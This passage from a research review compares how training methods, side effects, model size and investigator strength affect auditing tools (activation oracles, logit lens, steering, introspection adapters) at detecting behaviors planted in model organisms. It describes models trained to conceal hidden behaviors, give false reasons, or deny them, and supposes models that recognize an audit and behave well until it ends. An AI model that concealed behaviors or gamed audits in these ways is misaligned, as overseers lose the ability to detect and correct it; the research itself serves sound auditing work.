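| Submarines | 20.7% | 80.5% | 74.9–77.5% |

Most models' rates are within six percentage points of the integrated model's. The main exceptions are the SDF cake models, whose rates are about seven points lower. Six points is a close match for submarines but a loose one for Italian food, where the highest rate is more than one and a half times the lowest.

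The methods needed very different amounts of training to make the behavior equally strong. For the submarine behavior, the integrated OLMo model was trained on about 385,000 examples, nearly all unrelated to the behavior, while the unmixed post-hoc DPO model was trained on 368.

The researchers also checked that the behaviors were hard to find without white-box tools. A language model read ordinary outputs on unrelated subjects and tried to guess what was unusual about the model that wrote them. It nearly always failed, but it had some success with the OLMo submarine models trained with SDF. The researchers therefore excluded the SDF submarine models for both base models from the main results, which leaves only two behaviors for comparing SDF with the other methods.

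The audit then used four tools to look for the behaviors: activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. It applied all four to the difference between a model's activations and those of a common ancestor, the model from before the DPO stage. This difference includes a full DPO stage for both post-hoc and integrated models, so integrated models aren't harder to read simply because their difference contains more unrelated change.

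For the oracles and for steering, a language model that didn't know the behavior read the output and guessed what it was, and a judge scored the guess. For the two lenses, a judge that knew the behavior marked which of the top 100 tokens were related to it, and the score was the total probability of those tokens.

Szablewski and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders in an earlier version of the study, but dropped them from the main results because only one of the 12 models they tested scored above the noise on unrelated prompts.

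### What still differs between training methods

Equal expression rates did not produce equal scores. The logit lens results for submarines in OLMo are a clear example:

| Training method | Expression rate | Probability of related tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 0.034 |
| Post-hoc DPO, mixed | 77.5% | 0.095 |
| Post-hoc DPO, unmixed | 74.9% | 0.208 |
| TD, mixed | 76.6% | 0.162 |
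| TD, unmixed | 75.2% | 0.687 |

The integrated model mentions submarines most often, yet its score is a twentieth of the unmixed TD model's, so the small differences in expression rate can't explain the gap. The objective seems to matter too, since unmixed TD scores more than three times as high as unmixed post-hoc DPO on the same examples of the behavior, although the TD model was also trained on more of them. These scores come from the last layer, where the Jacobian lens is identical to the logit lens, so agreement between the two isn't independent confirmation.

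Szablewski and colleagues find that the ranking of training methods changes with the behavior and the tool, and sometimes with the base model, so unmixed TD models are not always the easiest to read. For the false cake facts, the SDF models had the highest logit lens scores, at 0.021 and 0.024, while the TD models scored below 0.001. The SDF models showed the behavior slightly less often than the others, so the imperfect match in behavior strength can't explain their higher scores.

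The most consistent pattern is that integrated models are hard to read. With activation oracles and with steering, they had essentially the lowest or second-lowest score for every behavior on both base models. They averaged 10.8% with the oracles, against 41.1% for trained models overall. The paper gives as a counterexample that the integrated OLMo model scored highest with the logit lens on Italian food. This counterexample is weak because the score comes from the middle layer, where the paper also places the lens's results for Italian food at or below the noise.

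The source of the examples also matters. For the submarine models, the researchers replaced the rewritten responses from existing datasets with fully synthetic ones and matched the expression rates again. The models trained on synthetic data were generally harder to read, though how much harder varied widely, and the ranking of the training methods changed. Describing a model organism by its training method alone is therefore not enough, since two models trained with "unmixed TD" to mention submarines equally often can still get quite different scores. Nobody has yet identified which feature of the data is responsible.

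Shuffling the training data, on the other hand, had little effect on the cake models' scores, which suggests that the differences between methods aren't just luck in individual training runs. This test was easy to pass, however, because the tools score near zero on the cake models, which leaves little room for variation. Repeating it with the submarine models, whose scores differ widely, would be more convincing.

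### Students that learn the behavior from another model

The hardest models to read were mostly the distilled students. To make each student, Szablewski and colleagues had a teacher with the behavior respond to prompts about the subject that triggers it, then trained an ordinary model on the responses. In each pair, one model was Gemma and the other was OLMo. Subliminal learning mainly occurs between models with the same starting point, so they chose this pairing so that students would learn only from the content of the responses.

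The 96 students come from eight kinds of teacher (the seven training methods and an ordinary model with a prompt describing the behavior), three behaviors, two base models, and training data with or without responses to unrelated prompts. The main results exclude eight students of the SDF submarine models and one student that wrote incoherently.

The researchers matched each student of a trained teacher to that teacher on how often it expressed the behavior. With activation oracles, these students scored 16.3% on average, while the trained models scored 41.1%. The students' average was lower for every behavior on both base models, by 5 to 55 percentage points.

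Every student counts as a TD model because it learned from example conversations, but its conversations were written by a teacher. For ordinary TD models, a language model or a rewriting step deliberately puts the behavior into every conversation. A teacher writes in its usual way and shows the behavior only some of the time. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the ordinary post-hoc models are easy to read partly because their training data has an unnatural style, and that students don't inherit this style.

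The differences between students partly support and partly complicate this explanation. Students of DPO teachers averaged 5.6%, students of SDF teachers 21.7% and students of TD teachers 28.9%. All of them learned by the same method and were about as likely as their teachers to show the behavior, so something in the teachers' responses must depend on how the teachers learned the behavior. TD teachers may imitate the style of their training conversations and pass some of it on. Students would then inherit part of the unnatural style after all, and only those with DPO teachers would mostly avoid it.

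Distillation alone doesn't guarantee a hard test for audit tools. The oracles scored relatively high on students of prompted teachers. However, some of these students also brought up the behavior in unrelated conversations or were easy to identify from their ordinary outputs, so the scores don't isolate the effect of distillation.

Students of post-hoc DPO teachers averaged 6.0%, below the 10.8% of the integrated models. This is useful to people who build benchmarks, because integrated training takes about four hours on four high-end processors and requires the developers' original data, which is rarely public. Post-hoc fine-tuning takes about half an hour on one processor. Benchmark builders can therefore use students to check whether a tool works only on easy cases, without the time and data that integrated training needs. Students show that a behavior can be both frequent and hard to read,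 but they may not be realistic, because nobody knows whether tendencies that arise by accident look more like those of a student or those of a TD model.

### Why dilution had mixed results

Minder and colleagues recommended mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training of model organisms. In the later study, this made less difference than one would expect. Eight pairs of OLMo models differ in whether the training data included an equal amount of unrelated data. With activation oracles, the mixed model scored substantially lower in two pairs, substantially higher in two, and about the same in the other four.

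Differences in the strength of the behavior may explain part of the disagreement. Minder and colleagues held the number of documents constant, so the diluted models learned the false facts less well. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until the expression rates matched, so dilution couldn't affect their results by weakening the behavior. They didn't always do this by adding relevant documents. The mixed SDF model for Italian food saw about 580 at twice the learning rate, compared with 224 for the unmixed model, but the mixed SDF model for cakes saw 720, compared with 960 for the unmixed model.

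The difference in dataset size may matter more. The earlier experiment used 40,000 documents on one false fact, which gives a model far more opportunity to overfit to the subject than a few hundred or a few thousand examples would. Minder and colleagues found that training on fewer documents weakens the shift. The unmixed models in the later study may therefore have started with a much smaller shift, leaving less for dilution to remove.

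The studies also used different tools. The earlier study examined the shift with Patchscope and steering, and the logit lens is closer to Patchscope than an activation oracle is. With the logit lens, the mixed models in the later study did tend to score lower, at least where the scores were above the noise. The unrelated data may also have been less varied than intended. For TD and DPO, it came from a dataset that Szablewski and colleagues later found had about 36% duplicate entries.

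An equal amount of unrelated data may be too little to make a model hard to read. Integrated training uses roughly 40 to 80 unrelated examples for each relevant one, and it does produce models that are hard to read. But it also differs from post-hoc training in when the model learns the behavior. Researchers could separate the effects of proportion and timing by running post-hoc DPO with 2% relevant data. If these models were as hard to read as integrated ones, the proportion would be the main cause, and researchers would not need a developer's original data to make model organisms harder to audit.

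Among the students, the effect of mixing in responses to unrelated prompts depended on the teacher's training method. It lowered the oracles' score by 17.4 percentage points on average for students of TD teachers, raised it by 9.8 points for students of SDF teachers, and made little difference for students of DPO teachers. Benchmark designers therefore can't assume that mixed models are harder to audit.

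### The expression rate as a matching variable

The study is in effect a test of measurement invariance, though it isn't presented as one. The training methods are the groups, and the expression rate is the outside measure of $\theta$. None of the four tools passes, since each scores differently across training methods even when the models have the same expression rate. This conclusion needs no anchor because the expression rate doesn't depend on the tools.

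Some training methods may make models harder to audit with any tool. That might explain why integrated models score low with most tools, but it can't explain the differences among the other methods, because their ranking changes from one tool to another.

Comparing a model with its ancestor may be part of the problem. For the Italian food behavior, activation oracles' scores varied widely across training methods when the oracles read the difference between the model's activations and its ancestor's. The scores were roughly constant when the oracles read only the model's own activations. The second setup looks less sensitive to the training method, but the tools generally did worse without the ancestor, and a tool that finds little in any model will also have constant scores.

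Matching models on expression rate leaves several things uncontrolled, the most important of which is probably the choice of prompts. The 435 test prompts come from the same collection as the training prompts for post-hoc TD and DPO, so those models practiced on very similar questions, while the SDF models learned from documents. An SDF model and a TD model could mention submarines equally often on these prompts but at different rates elsewhere, such as in a long conversation about a war film.

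The rate also doesn't measure how pronounced the behavior is in each response. A response that mentions a submarine once counts as much as one that discusses little else. Two models could also have the same rate but have learned different false facts about cakes, some of which may be easier to detect than others.

Errors by the judge can also make the match inaccurate. On labeled examples, the judge was about 99% accurate for cakes and submarines but only 89% for Italian food, where it is less clear what counts as a preference. As with AuditBench's judge, these errors matter mainly if they are more common for some training methods than for others.

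The tools mostly examine the model on unrelated prompts, so behavior that leaks outside the triggering subject could also affect the comparison. Szablewski and colleagues kept this leakage low, at 0.14% of responses on average for the trained models in the main results and never more than 1%. An automatic check also found these models coherent, so obvious loss of fluency is unlikely to explain the differences. The researchers didn't match how readily the models describe their own behavior, which differed greatly between AuditBench's SDF and TD models and would matter to an auditor who relies on confessions.

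Finally, each behavior has only one target rate. Tools tended to do better on behaviors with higher rates, but this may be because submarines are easier to recognize than a preference for Italian food. Training the submarine models to rates of 30%, 50% and 80% by each method would show whether the rate itself matters. It would also show whether a stronger behavior narrows the gap in tool performance between training methods, or whether integrated models stay hard to audit at every strength.

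## Other changes that training makes to a model organism

Two model organisms can give the same false advice about cakes equally often and still differ greatly in other ways. In *How to train your model organism*, Xilin Wang, David Bau and Byron Wallace show such a pair from the suite that Szablewski and colleagues built. In ordinary conversation, one model answers normally and the other gets stuck repeating itself. The logit lens shows baking-related words more often in the fluent model.

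Side effects like this can make an audit easier or harder. An auditor learns little by talking to a model that can't hold a conversation, and a medical model that has lost much of its medical knowledge may make so many ordinary mistakes that a biased pattern is hard to spot. But a model that recites its training documents reveals its hidden behavior. The fabricated user turns in AuditBench's first KTO models were also a side effect.

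### Measuring the damage

Wang, Bau and Wallace compare each model organism with the original model on five points:

| What they check | How they measure it |
|---|---|
| Behavior | Expression rate on prompts with the trigger, and on matching prompts without it |
| Knowledge | Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, and sometimes on questions from the model's own field |
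| Chat quality | A language model's grades for answers to the 80 questions of MT-Bench |
| Naturalness of reasoning | How often a judge can tell the model's written reasoning from the original's |
| Naturalness of activations | How many tokens decoded from the change in activations relate to the training subject |

The prompts without the trigger identify models that have learned the behavior too broadly. For example, a model that diagnoses every patient with arthritis has no bias specific to women, even though it diagnoses every woman with arthritis.

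For the reasoning check, both models solve the same school mathematics problems. The judge sees a few labeled solutions from each and then guesses which model wrote a new one. If it guesses correctly a fraction $d$ of the time, the score is $\min(2(1-d),\,1)$. Random guessing ($d = 0.5$) gives a score of 1, and guessing correctly three times in four gives 0.5. The activation check uses Patchscope on the opening tokens of web pages, as Minder and colleagues did.

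Few researchers had made these checks before. Wang, Bau and Wallace list 11 earlier projects, all of which measured the expression rate. None fully measured chat quality, and AuditBench measured none of the last four points.

### Retraining the Pando models

The first models they reexamined come from *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026). Each of the 720 Pando models reads a description with ten fields, such as a car's brand, price and color, and answers yes or no according to a secret decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. An agent sees ten of these decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and writes a rule. A second language model applies that rule to 90 new cases, and the score is the share of the Pando model's decisions it predicts correctly.

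Zhong and colleagues also trained a third of the models to give the true reason for their decision after each answer, a third to give a false reason, and a third to give no reason.

| What the agent had besides ten decisions | No reason | True reason | False reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's continuation of "yes, because" or "no, because" | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
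| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

Prefilling works best on models trained to explain themselves truthfully and worst on models trained to mislead. Relevance patching, which estimates how much each field contributed to the answer, helps on all three groups. Researchers who tested only truthful models would therefore have concluded that white-box tools add nothing beyond asking the model a simple question.

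Wang, Bau and Wallace started with 80 of the car-buying models that give no reason. Zhong and colleagues had used SFT to train each one on 100,000 examples with one-word answers, which damaged the models' other skills. Their chat quality averaged 86% of the original model's, and their reasoning score was 0.47. For each model, Wang, Bau and Wallace used DPO to train a counterpart that followed the same rule with at least 95% accuracy. The counterparts' chat quality was about 94% of the original model's, and their reasoning score was about 0.88.

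They ran Pando's tools on both versions and tested whether changes in the scores predicted changes in each tool's success. Changes in the four scores did predict changes in the logit lens's success, together explaining 25% of the variation beyond what the depth of the decision tree explained. The lens tended to improve most where knowledge and chat quality recovered most. For example, one model usually rejected BMWs. Before retraining, the agent using the lens found a rule based on price alone in four of five runs. After retraining, "BMW" moved up the lens's lists in most of the cases where the model answered no, and the agent's rule included the brand in four of five runs.

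This result is fairly narrow. Of the other eight methods, only circuit tracing showed a link that remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and leaving out a single model could make that link disappear. The logit lens also did not help on average in the original Pando experiments. Results vary a lot between runs too. On one model, five runs with relevance patching scored between 47% and 87%.

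Such correlations can be misleading. Among the 80 released models, the agent recovered the rules of models with better knowledge and chat quality more easily with nearly every tool, because those models tended to have simpler rules. A simple rule is easier to guess, and training a model to follow it does less damage. Some trees with three fields depend on only one, because the other branches lead to the same answer. The pattern was just as strong for the agent that saw only the ten decisions, whose success can't depend on how well the model chats. When Wang, Bau and Wallace controlled for how well a single field could reproduce each rule, the correlations nearly vanished.

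They argue that comparing each model with its own retrained version avoids this problem, since both follow the same rule. That is true only if the rule's simplicity matters equally under both training methods. Chat quality fell faster with tree depth under SFT than under DPO, so complicated rules left more room for improvement. The analysis adjusts for depth, but depth is an imperfect measure of complexity.

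### Correlations that depend on the tool and the bias

Wang, Bau and Wallace also tested 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' OLMo models. Among models with the same behavior, the logit lens tended to work better on those that had stayed closer to the original model. Its success correlated with general knowledge (+0.76), chat quality (+0.61) and the naturalness of reasoning (+0.58).

These correlations hold only when the lens reads the model's own activations. When it reads the difference between those activations and an earlier model's, as in the main results of Szablewski and colleagues, the correlation is +0.16 with knowledge and +0.01 with chat quality. With activation oracles, the correlations are all slightly negative and not statistically significant. Loss of knowledge or fluency therefore doesn't explain why those main results varied so much with the training method, though 19 models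 are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

The two ways of using the lens rank the training methods in nearly opposite orders. On the submarine models' own activations, integrated training gives the highest score instead of the lowest. But these scores are tiny. The related tokens have a total probability of 0.00087 in the integrated model and 0.00016 in the TD models.

The training objective accounts for most of the +0.76. A randomly chosen DPO model has a 90% chance of scoring higher than an SFT model on knowledge and a 96% chance of scoring higher on the logit lens. DPO could produce these two advantages separately, in which case restoring an SFT model's knowledge would not improve its logit lens score.

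The largest test used new models based on Llama 3.1 8B, each with one of three biases in answering multiple-choice medical questions. One group tends to diagnose women with rheumatoid arthritis, one recommends aggressive treatment for young patients, and one prefers low doses for Asian patients. An auditing agent investigated 163 of these models, and a judge graded its description of each model's bias from 1 to 5.

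Whether damage to a model's other abilities was linked to easier or harder auditing depended on the bias. Among models with the race bias, those with more medical knowledge produced more relevant words under the Jacobian lens (a correlation of +0.49) and mentioned the bias more often in their reasoning (+0.34). Among models with the gender or age bias, those with better chat quality produced fewer relevant words under the lens (−0.40 for gender and −0.49 for age). A researcher who studied only one bias could therefore have concluded that damage makes models harder to audit or that it makes them easier to audit, depending on the bias they chose.

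The links with the agent's actual success are weaker. Of the 60 correlations between the five scores and the agent's grades, across three biases and four sets of tools, only one remained significant after correction for multiple tests. It was −0.37, between chat quality and black-box success on the gender bias. Because the 163 models include SFT, DPO and merged versions, the training method could again be affecting both the scores and the grades. Wang, Bau and Wallace acknowledge that they haven't shown that side effects cause changes in audit results.

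### Leaked documents and broken reasoning

In *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (June 2026), an informal Arcadia Alignment note on two to three weeks of work, Daniel Tan and colleagues tested other well-known model organisms for damage. These were AuditBench models, models trained to play characters such as a poet, and models that became broadly misaligned after training on narrowly harmful data. The tests covered general knowledge, instruction following, needless refusals, how well the models predict web text, and how consistent their preferences are when they have to choose between outcomes.

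Most models kept their general knowledge, but almost all of them had much less consistent preferences than the originals. Many also followed instructions less well and predicted web text less accurately. No model came close to its original on every test.

In AuditBench, the Qwen3-14B model that defers to users formatted its reasoning correctly only 56% of the time, compared with 100% for ordinary Qwen, and sometimes began it with junk tokens. The Qwen3-14B models trained with SDF also repeated material from their training documents. Even when no system prompt mentioned PRISM-4, 15.2% of 18,584 completions referred to PRISM-4 or its fictional developer. When asked what inspired an author to write a book, the model that flatters users answered that it was PRISM-4's habit of offering "personalized praise".

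In a sample of 300 leaks, 41% had no connection to the prompt, and about half of those described the hidden behavior as a documented fact. These figures imply that roughly 3% of all completions revealed the behavior when nothing in the prompt called for it. An auditor would probably find it by reading a few hundred completions, without any special tool.

Several readers disputed how bad the damage is. One of AuditBench's developers replied that they had deliberately trained the Qwen models without reasoning, in a format with no place for it, which probably explains the broken reasoning. AuditBench's main results also come from the Llama models. Another reader pointed out that chat models needn't be good at predicting web text, and that a model trained to be poetic will naturally follow precise instructions less well. This reader thought the real problem was that the planted behaviors are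 too conspicuous for a good test of audit tools.

The strongest evidence, the leaks, supports that view. Independent researchers commented that they had found similar leaks in many public model organisms. Their tool generates many completions and ranks them by how much more probable they are under the model organism than under a reference model. They reported that an auditor with this tool identified the behavior in 73% of AuditBench runs on average and in nearly all runs on SDF models. They also warned that future deceptive models wouldn't leak in this way, so success on current model organisms may be weak evidence of success on future models.

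### Behaviors that barely took hold

Training can also fail to instill the behavior, and researchers may then blame a tool for missing a behavior that is barely present. Before using AuditBench's Qwen3-14B models, Kane and colleagues checked 13 of the TD models with KTO concealment against two preregistered criteria. A model had to show its behavior on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it. It also had to do so more often than ordinary Qwen, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points.

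Only seven of the 13 models passed. The six that failed were the models that favor Russia, flatter users, defer to users, promote themselves, hide messages about AI welfare in data, and write reward functions with loopholes. A tool that detected the behavior in every model that passed and in none that failed would look mediocre, with a detection rate of 54%.

A model can fail the check and still have the behavior. The preference for Russia is meant to be subtle, but the judge was told to give no credit to a response whose conclusion was neutral or favored the West. A model trained on a behavior such as flattery may also fail because ordinary Qwen does it too. Whether or not the behavior is present, a tool's failure to detect it in one of these models is weak evidence against the tool.

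Wang, Bau and Wallace had similar trouble with the medical biases in their models. They required the models with the age and race biases to choose the biased answer on at least 60% of questions with the trigger and at most 30% without it. For the gender bias, the limits were 75% and 5%. Only 163 of 603 candidate models met these requirements, and the audit excluded the rest.

### Training that does less damage

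Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend DPO over SFT. On the three medical biases, SFT models kept 74–89% of the original model's accuracy on general medical questions, while DPO models kept 88–99%. The reason for this difference is unclear. DPO implicitly discourages a model from moving far from its starting point, so the researchers tried adding an explicit penalty of this kind to SFT, but it barely changed medical accuracy.

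Their version of DPO adds an SFT term that directly raises the probability of the preferred response, because ordinary DPO only raises it relative to that of the rejected response. Without this term, the models with the race bias gave no readable answer 70% of the time, and none of the six training settings produced a usable model. DPO can therefore damage a model more than SFT if researchers run it carelessly.

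They also recommend *model merging*, which averages weights as WaXup does, but combines the trained model with its original. The trained weights get a share $q$ and the original weights $1-q$. With a LoRA adapter, this multiplies the correction $BA$ by $q$. Merging is useful if lowering $q$ reduces the side effects before it weakens the behavior. In one model with the age bias, the expression rate stayed about the same down to $q = 0.8$ and fell below the required level only at 0.6 or lower. Medical accuracy rose from 82% to 97% of the original's as $q$ decreased over the range they tried.

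Merging has a small average benefit. It raised the combined score of the DPO models from 0.958 to 0.970 for the age bias and by 0.005 or less for the other two. Merging also preserves the direction of the weight change. An auditor who has the original model can multiply the difference between the merged and original weights by $1/q$ to recover the unmerged model, so merging should offer little protection against tools that compare the merged model with the original.

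The third recommendation is not to mix in general chat data without a specific reason. This conflicts with the advice of Minder and colleagues, who found that unrelated data weakens the telltale shift in activations. In all six comparisons by Wang, Bau and Wallace, mixing in an equal amount of chat data made the models' reasoning easier to recognize, because the models picked up its style. For example, 11.1% of the DPO models' solutions to math problems contained bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% of the original model's. The medical training left almost no trace in the activations even without chat data, so mixing was not needed to remove it.

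The case against mixing depends almost entirely on this one score. For the DPO models, adding chat data slightly improved medical accuracy and lowered the combined score by less than 0.01. The change in style also probably doesn't matter to an auditor. Frequent bulleted lists show that someone has trained the model further, but they don't point to a bias about young patients. The naturalness of reasoning did not correlate significantly with the agent's success on any of the three biases. The shift that Minder and colleagues describe is more serious because it reveals the subject of the training.

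The decision to mix should therefore depend on whether the model has a revealing trace to remove, and mixing doesn't always remove it. In the activation check on Szablewski and colleagues' models, mixing reduced the share of relevant tokens from 4.6% to 0.3% in the SDF models that prefer Italian food. In the SDF cake models, which had by far the strongest trace, the share was 22.5% without mixing and 25.2% with it. Pando, by Zhong and colleagues, found that adding web text or chat data did not significantly help white-box tools.

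A possible compromise is to mix ordinary replies written by the original model into the training data. This would make the training less concentrated on one subject without introducing a new style.

### Why a high score doesn't make a model organism realistic

All of these scores measure similarity to the original model, which would get a perfect score on everything except the behavior. Training that changes very little therefore scores well, and merging raises the scores almost by construction. Wang, Bau and Wallace warn that the scores will become less meaningful if researchers optimize for them, as does Arcadia Alignment.

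Ordinary training also changes real models a great deal. As a control, Wang, Bau and Wallace trained models only on chat data with no medical bias, taken from the collections that OLMo 3's developers used to turn that model into an assistant. These models scored 0.81 with SFT and 0.86 with DPO on the naturalness of reasoning, while the biased DPO models trained without chat data averaged at least 0.95. By this measure, those biased models were more natural than the models given ordinary assistant training. A bad tendency that arose by accident during such training would come with many other changes, so a model organism that closely resembles its original would imitate that case poorly.

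Arcadia Alignment separates two kinds of realism. The first is whether the finished model behaves like something a developer might release, which benchmarks can partly test. The second is whether a plausible training process could have produced the behavior, which is hard to measure. The retrained Pando models score well on the first, but their training is implausible because no developer would train a chatbot on 100,000 examples of a secret rule for buying cars.

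## Model size and choice of base model

AuditBench's tool results come from a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while Szablewski and colleagues worked with models of about one billion. The two studies differ on which training route makes a model easier to audit. In AuditBench, SDF models are clearly easier than TD models, but in the small models the easier route depends on the behavior and the tool. This difference could be due to model size, but it could also be due to the studies' different base models (the models into which researchers train a behavior), investigators or kinds of synthetic document.

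### Why scale could matter

A larger model may be easier to audit because it can describe its own tendencies better, but it may also be harder. The residual stream has 8,192 numbers per token in Llama 3.3 70B and 2,048 in OLMo 2 1B, so a behavior could take up a smaller share of the larger model's activations and be harder to read there. A capable enough model might also recognize an audit and behave well until it ends. We can't tell from current model organisms how much this matters. Prasanna and colleagues point out that AuditBench's models deny their behavior because they were trained to conceal it, not because of abilities such as awareness of their situation.

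Base models of the same size differ too, because their developers used different architectures, data and post-training (the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant). The base model also determines which tools an auditor can use, since researchers have to train sparse autoencoders and activation oracles for each model. AuditBench uses autoencoders that Goodfire released for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, so an auditor of a Qwen model would need different ones.

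The investigator can affect the result of an audit without changing the audited model. A stronger investigator could choose better inputs, use tools that a weaker one neglects, and understand evidence that a weaker one misreads.

### OLMo and Gemma

Szablewski and colleagues trained the same three behaviors into OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, which are different base models of about the same size. When the behavior was a preference for Italian food, activation oracles and steering ranked the training methods in largely the same order on both models. The order differed substantially for the false cake facts, and the results for submarines were mixed.

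The submarine result is probably the better evidence that the base model matters, because the OLMo cake models' scores are near zero, and the ranking of scores that low can change for trivial reasons. Most other combinations of method and base model have only one training run, so some of the changes in ranking could be chance.

Integrated models were hard to read on both base models, the one pattern that mostly carried over. Even this comparison is inexact, because Google hasn't published Gemma's post-training data. An integrated Gemma model therefore can't reproduce Gemma's own training the way the OLMo models reproduce OLMo's.

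Small models from different families also respond differently to unrelated training data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, mixing in web text removed the trace fastest from Llama 3.2 1B, which also lost the most belief in the false facts. In Qwen3 1.7B, some relevant tokens remained even with two web samples for every document.

Szablewski and colleagues conclude that researchers should retest a tool on each new base model. They also want their study repeated on larger models, because one-billion-parameter models are probably too small for more sophisticated behaviors.

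### Activation traces from 1 to 32 billion parameters

Minder and colleagues found readable traces in models from 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used SDF to train the same five false facts into two models from one family, Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 32B. The larger model has about 19 times as many parameters, but its traces still revealed the subject of the training.

To see what affected the agent's grades, they fitted an ordered logistic regression. For each grade $k$ from 1 to 4, such a model sets

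$$\ln\frac{P(\text{grade} > k)}{P(\text{grade} \le k)} = \eta - c_k,$$

where $c_k$ is a threshold and $\eta$ adds up the contributions of the base model, the agent, the grader, the type of model organism, the number of questions allowed and access to the activation readings. The contributions of most base models were indistinguishable from zero, so the grades show no clear trend with size. Gemma 2 9B came out modestly lower, but it appears only among the models that play the secret-word game, so its estimate rests on three model organisms.

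This is weak evidence that size makes no difference. The regression averages each base model's contribution over agents with and without the readings. As Minder and colleagues describe it, the regression has no term that would let the readings help more on one base model than on another. The traces were also extremely strong, because each model was trained on 40,000 documents about a single false fact. A weaker trace might remain in a model with 1.7 billion parameters and disappear in one with 32 billion.

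Activation oracles offer no better comparison so far. Karvonen and colleagues trained them for Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which come from different families, and the secrets differed too. The Gemma oracle named a secret word 21% of the time, and the Llama oracle recovered a hidden instruction 59% of the time. But the Gemma model had learned its word in training, whereas the Llama model had received its instruction in encoded form in the prompt, so the higher score may have nothing to do with size.

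### Self-reports in larger models

The clearest effect of size within one model family appears with introspection adapters, which train a model to describe its own behavior. Shenoy and colleagues built them for Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 14 billion parameters, using the same five categories of behavior and only SFT. On behaviors absent from the adapter's training, the share of correct self-reports rose from 37.7% for the smallest model to 77.3% for the largest. Without an adapter, it stayed below 10% at every size, so the larger models gained more from the training.

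The adapter runs inside the model it audits, so a larger target also means a larger audit tool. A 14-billion-parameter model may store clearer information about its own behavior, or it may just be better at learning to report what it stores. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. It also doesn't match the models on expression rate, so the larger ones may have learned the behaviors better.

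That last possibility is a concern for SDF. Slocum and colleagues measured how deeply models believe implanted facts, meaning whether they apply a fact in related tasks, defend it when challenged, and represent it internally the way they represent true statements. They report that this depth stays constant or increases with model size. If the same documents produce a stronger belief in a larger model, an auditor may find the belief more easily simply because it is stronger.

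Results on AuditBench are consistent with the idea that larger models self-report better, but they don't isolate the effect of size. Shenoy and colleagues used adapters trained by SFT on seven categories of behavior and got correct self-reports from the Qwen3-14B models about 10% of the time. The Llama 3.3 70B models averaged 25.6% when the seven categories included harmless role-play, as they did for Qwen, and 40.5% when they didn't. But the results of Boëlle and colleagues imply an average of just under 20% on Qwen3-14B with a different training recipe, which closes much of the gap to 25.6% without a larger model. The Qwen models may also show their behaviors less reliably. Kane and colleagues tested the behavior strength of 13 Qwen models, and six failed. It is unclear how many of the Llama models would pass.

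Boëlle and colleagues also trained adapters on two sizes of Gemma 3, 1B and 4B, to describe ordinary language tasks such as translation. Averaging models' weights to create extra training examples helped at both sizes, but these models had no hidden behavior to conceal.

### Distillation into other base models

Prasanna and colleagues' distillation experiment seems at first to show a large effect of size. These are the students' confession rates for teachers with SFT concealment, under the system prompt that forbids denials:

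| Student | Same pretrained weights as the teacher's base model? | Same post-training? | Confession rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | Yes | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | No | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | No | 18% |

The 8B student differs from the others in more than size, because Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B and 70B from separate starting weights. The two 70B students share their pretrained weights but differ in post-training, and that difference had almost no effect on the result.

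Earlier work on subliminal learning makes shared origin the more likely explanation. Subliminal learning occurred between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, for example, which share a starting point but had different post-training. One plausible reason is that when a student's weights are close to its teacher's, the easiest way for it to imitate the teacher is to make the same change that gave the teacher its behavior. A model with unrelated weights can learn to give the same answers through different changes, which don't necessarily produce the hidden behavior.

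The experiment doesn't rule out an effect of size. Ruling one out would require a 70B student of unrelated origin, or an 8B teacher with a student from the same 8B model. Transfer doesn't strictly require a shared origin. In another experiment in the same paper, Llama 3.3 70B picked up a preference for an animal from a Qwen model's answers, even after the researchers removed every answer that mentioned the animal. They suspect that such a preference passes between model families because it is much simpler than AuditBench's behaviors.

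In all three rows, the audited model is a 70B teacher, and the student is in effect an audit tool. The result bears on who can use this tool, because a developer can distill a suspect model into an earlier version of the same model, but an outside auditor may have only unrelated models.

Every student in Szablewski and colleagues' study had a different base model from its teacher, so it is unclear whether a student with the same base model as its teacher would be as hard to read.

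### Stronger investigators

AuditBench relies on Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic released in October 2025, to run the investigations, write the inputs for the scaffolded tools, play the auditor in Petri and filter the autoencoder's features. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that careful scaffolding may matter less as agents become more capable. No one appears to have published a rerun of AuditBench with a stronger investigator, which would test this.

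The best available evidence comes from Minder and colleagues, who repeated their audits with Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of GPT-5 and found no credible difference in grades. Both were strong models at the time, so the comparison covers a narrow range of capability. Having the activation readings helped a weaker agent even more than it helped GPT-5.

That seems to conflict with AuditBench, where a weak agent often gained nothing from its tools. The difference may come from the kind of evidence. The activation readings often contain a word for the subject of the training, such as "Culinary" for the cake model, which even a weak agent can use. A list of features about the input format of programming problems is useful only to an agent that can work out what it implies.

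Results also depend on how much work the investigator does. In Minder and colleagues' regression, agents that could ask more questions got better grades. Prasanna and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a few answers from a model and asked it to describe the hidden behavior. From three answers, it identified at least the general topic 78% of the time for the distilled students and 38% of the time for their teachers. This gap narrowed as it read more answers. AuditBench stops every investigation at 25,000 tokens, so the differences it finds between groups of models may likewise shrink in longer investigations.

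A stronger investigator wouldn't necessarily narrow the gap between training routes. One that made better use of plain text completion, for example, would probably improve mainly on SDF models, which would widen the gap.

### An experiment that would separate these effects

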